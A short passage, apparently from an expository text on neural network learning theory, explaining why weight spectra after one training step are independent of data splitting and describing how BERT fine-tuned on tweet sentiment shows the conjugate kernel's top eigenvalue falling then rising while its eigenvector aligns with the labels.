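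The formulas for the features and the test error depend on splitting the data, but the spectrum of the weights after one step does not, because the second layer keeps its initial weights during that step and ridge regression refits it only afterwards. Ordinary training reuses its data throughout, so a good fit on the training batch gives little information about the features.

The distinction between a spike's size and its alignment also applies to networks far outside the theory. Wang, Engel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. The largest eigenvalue of the network's conjugate kernel first fell and later rose, while the corresponding eigenvector became more aligned with the labels. Judged by the spike's size alone, the network would have seemed at first to be losing what it had learned.
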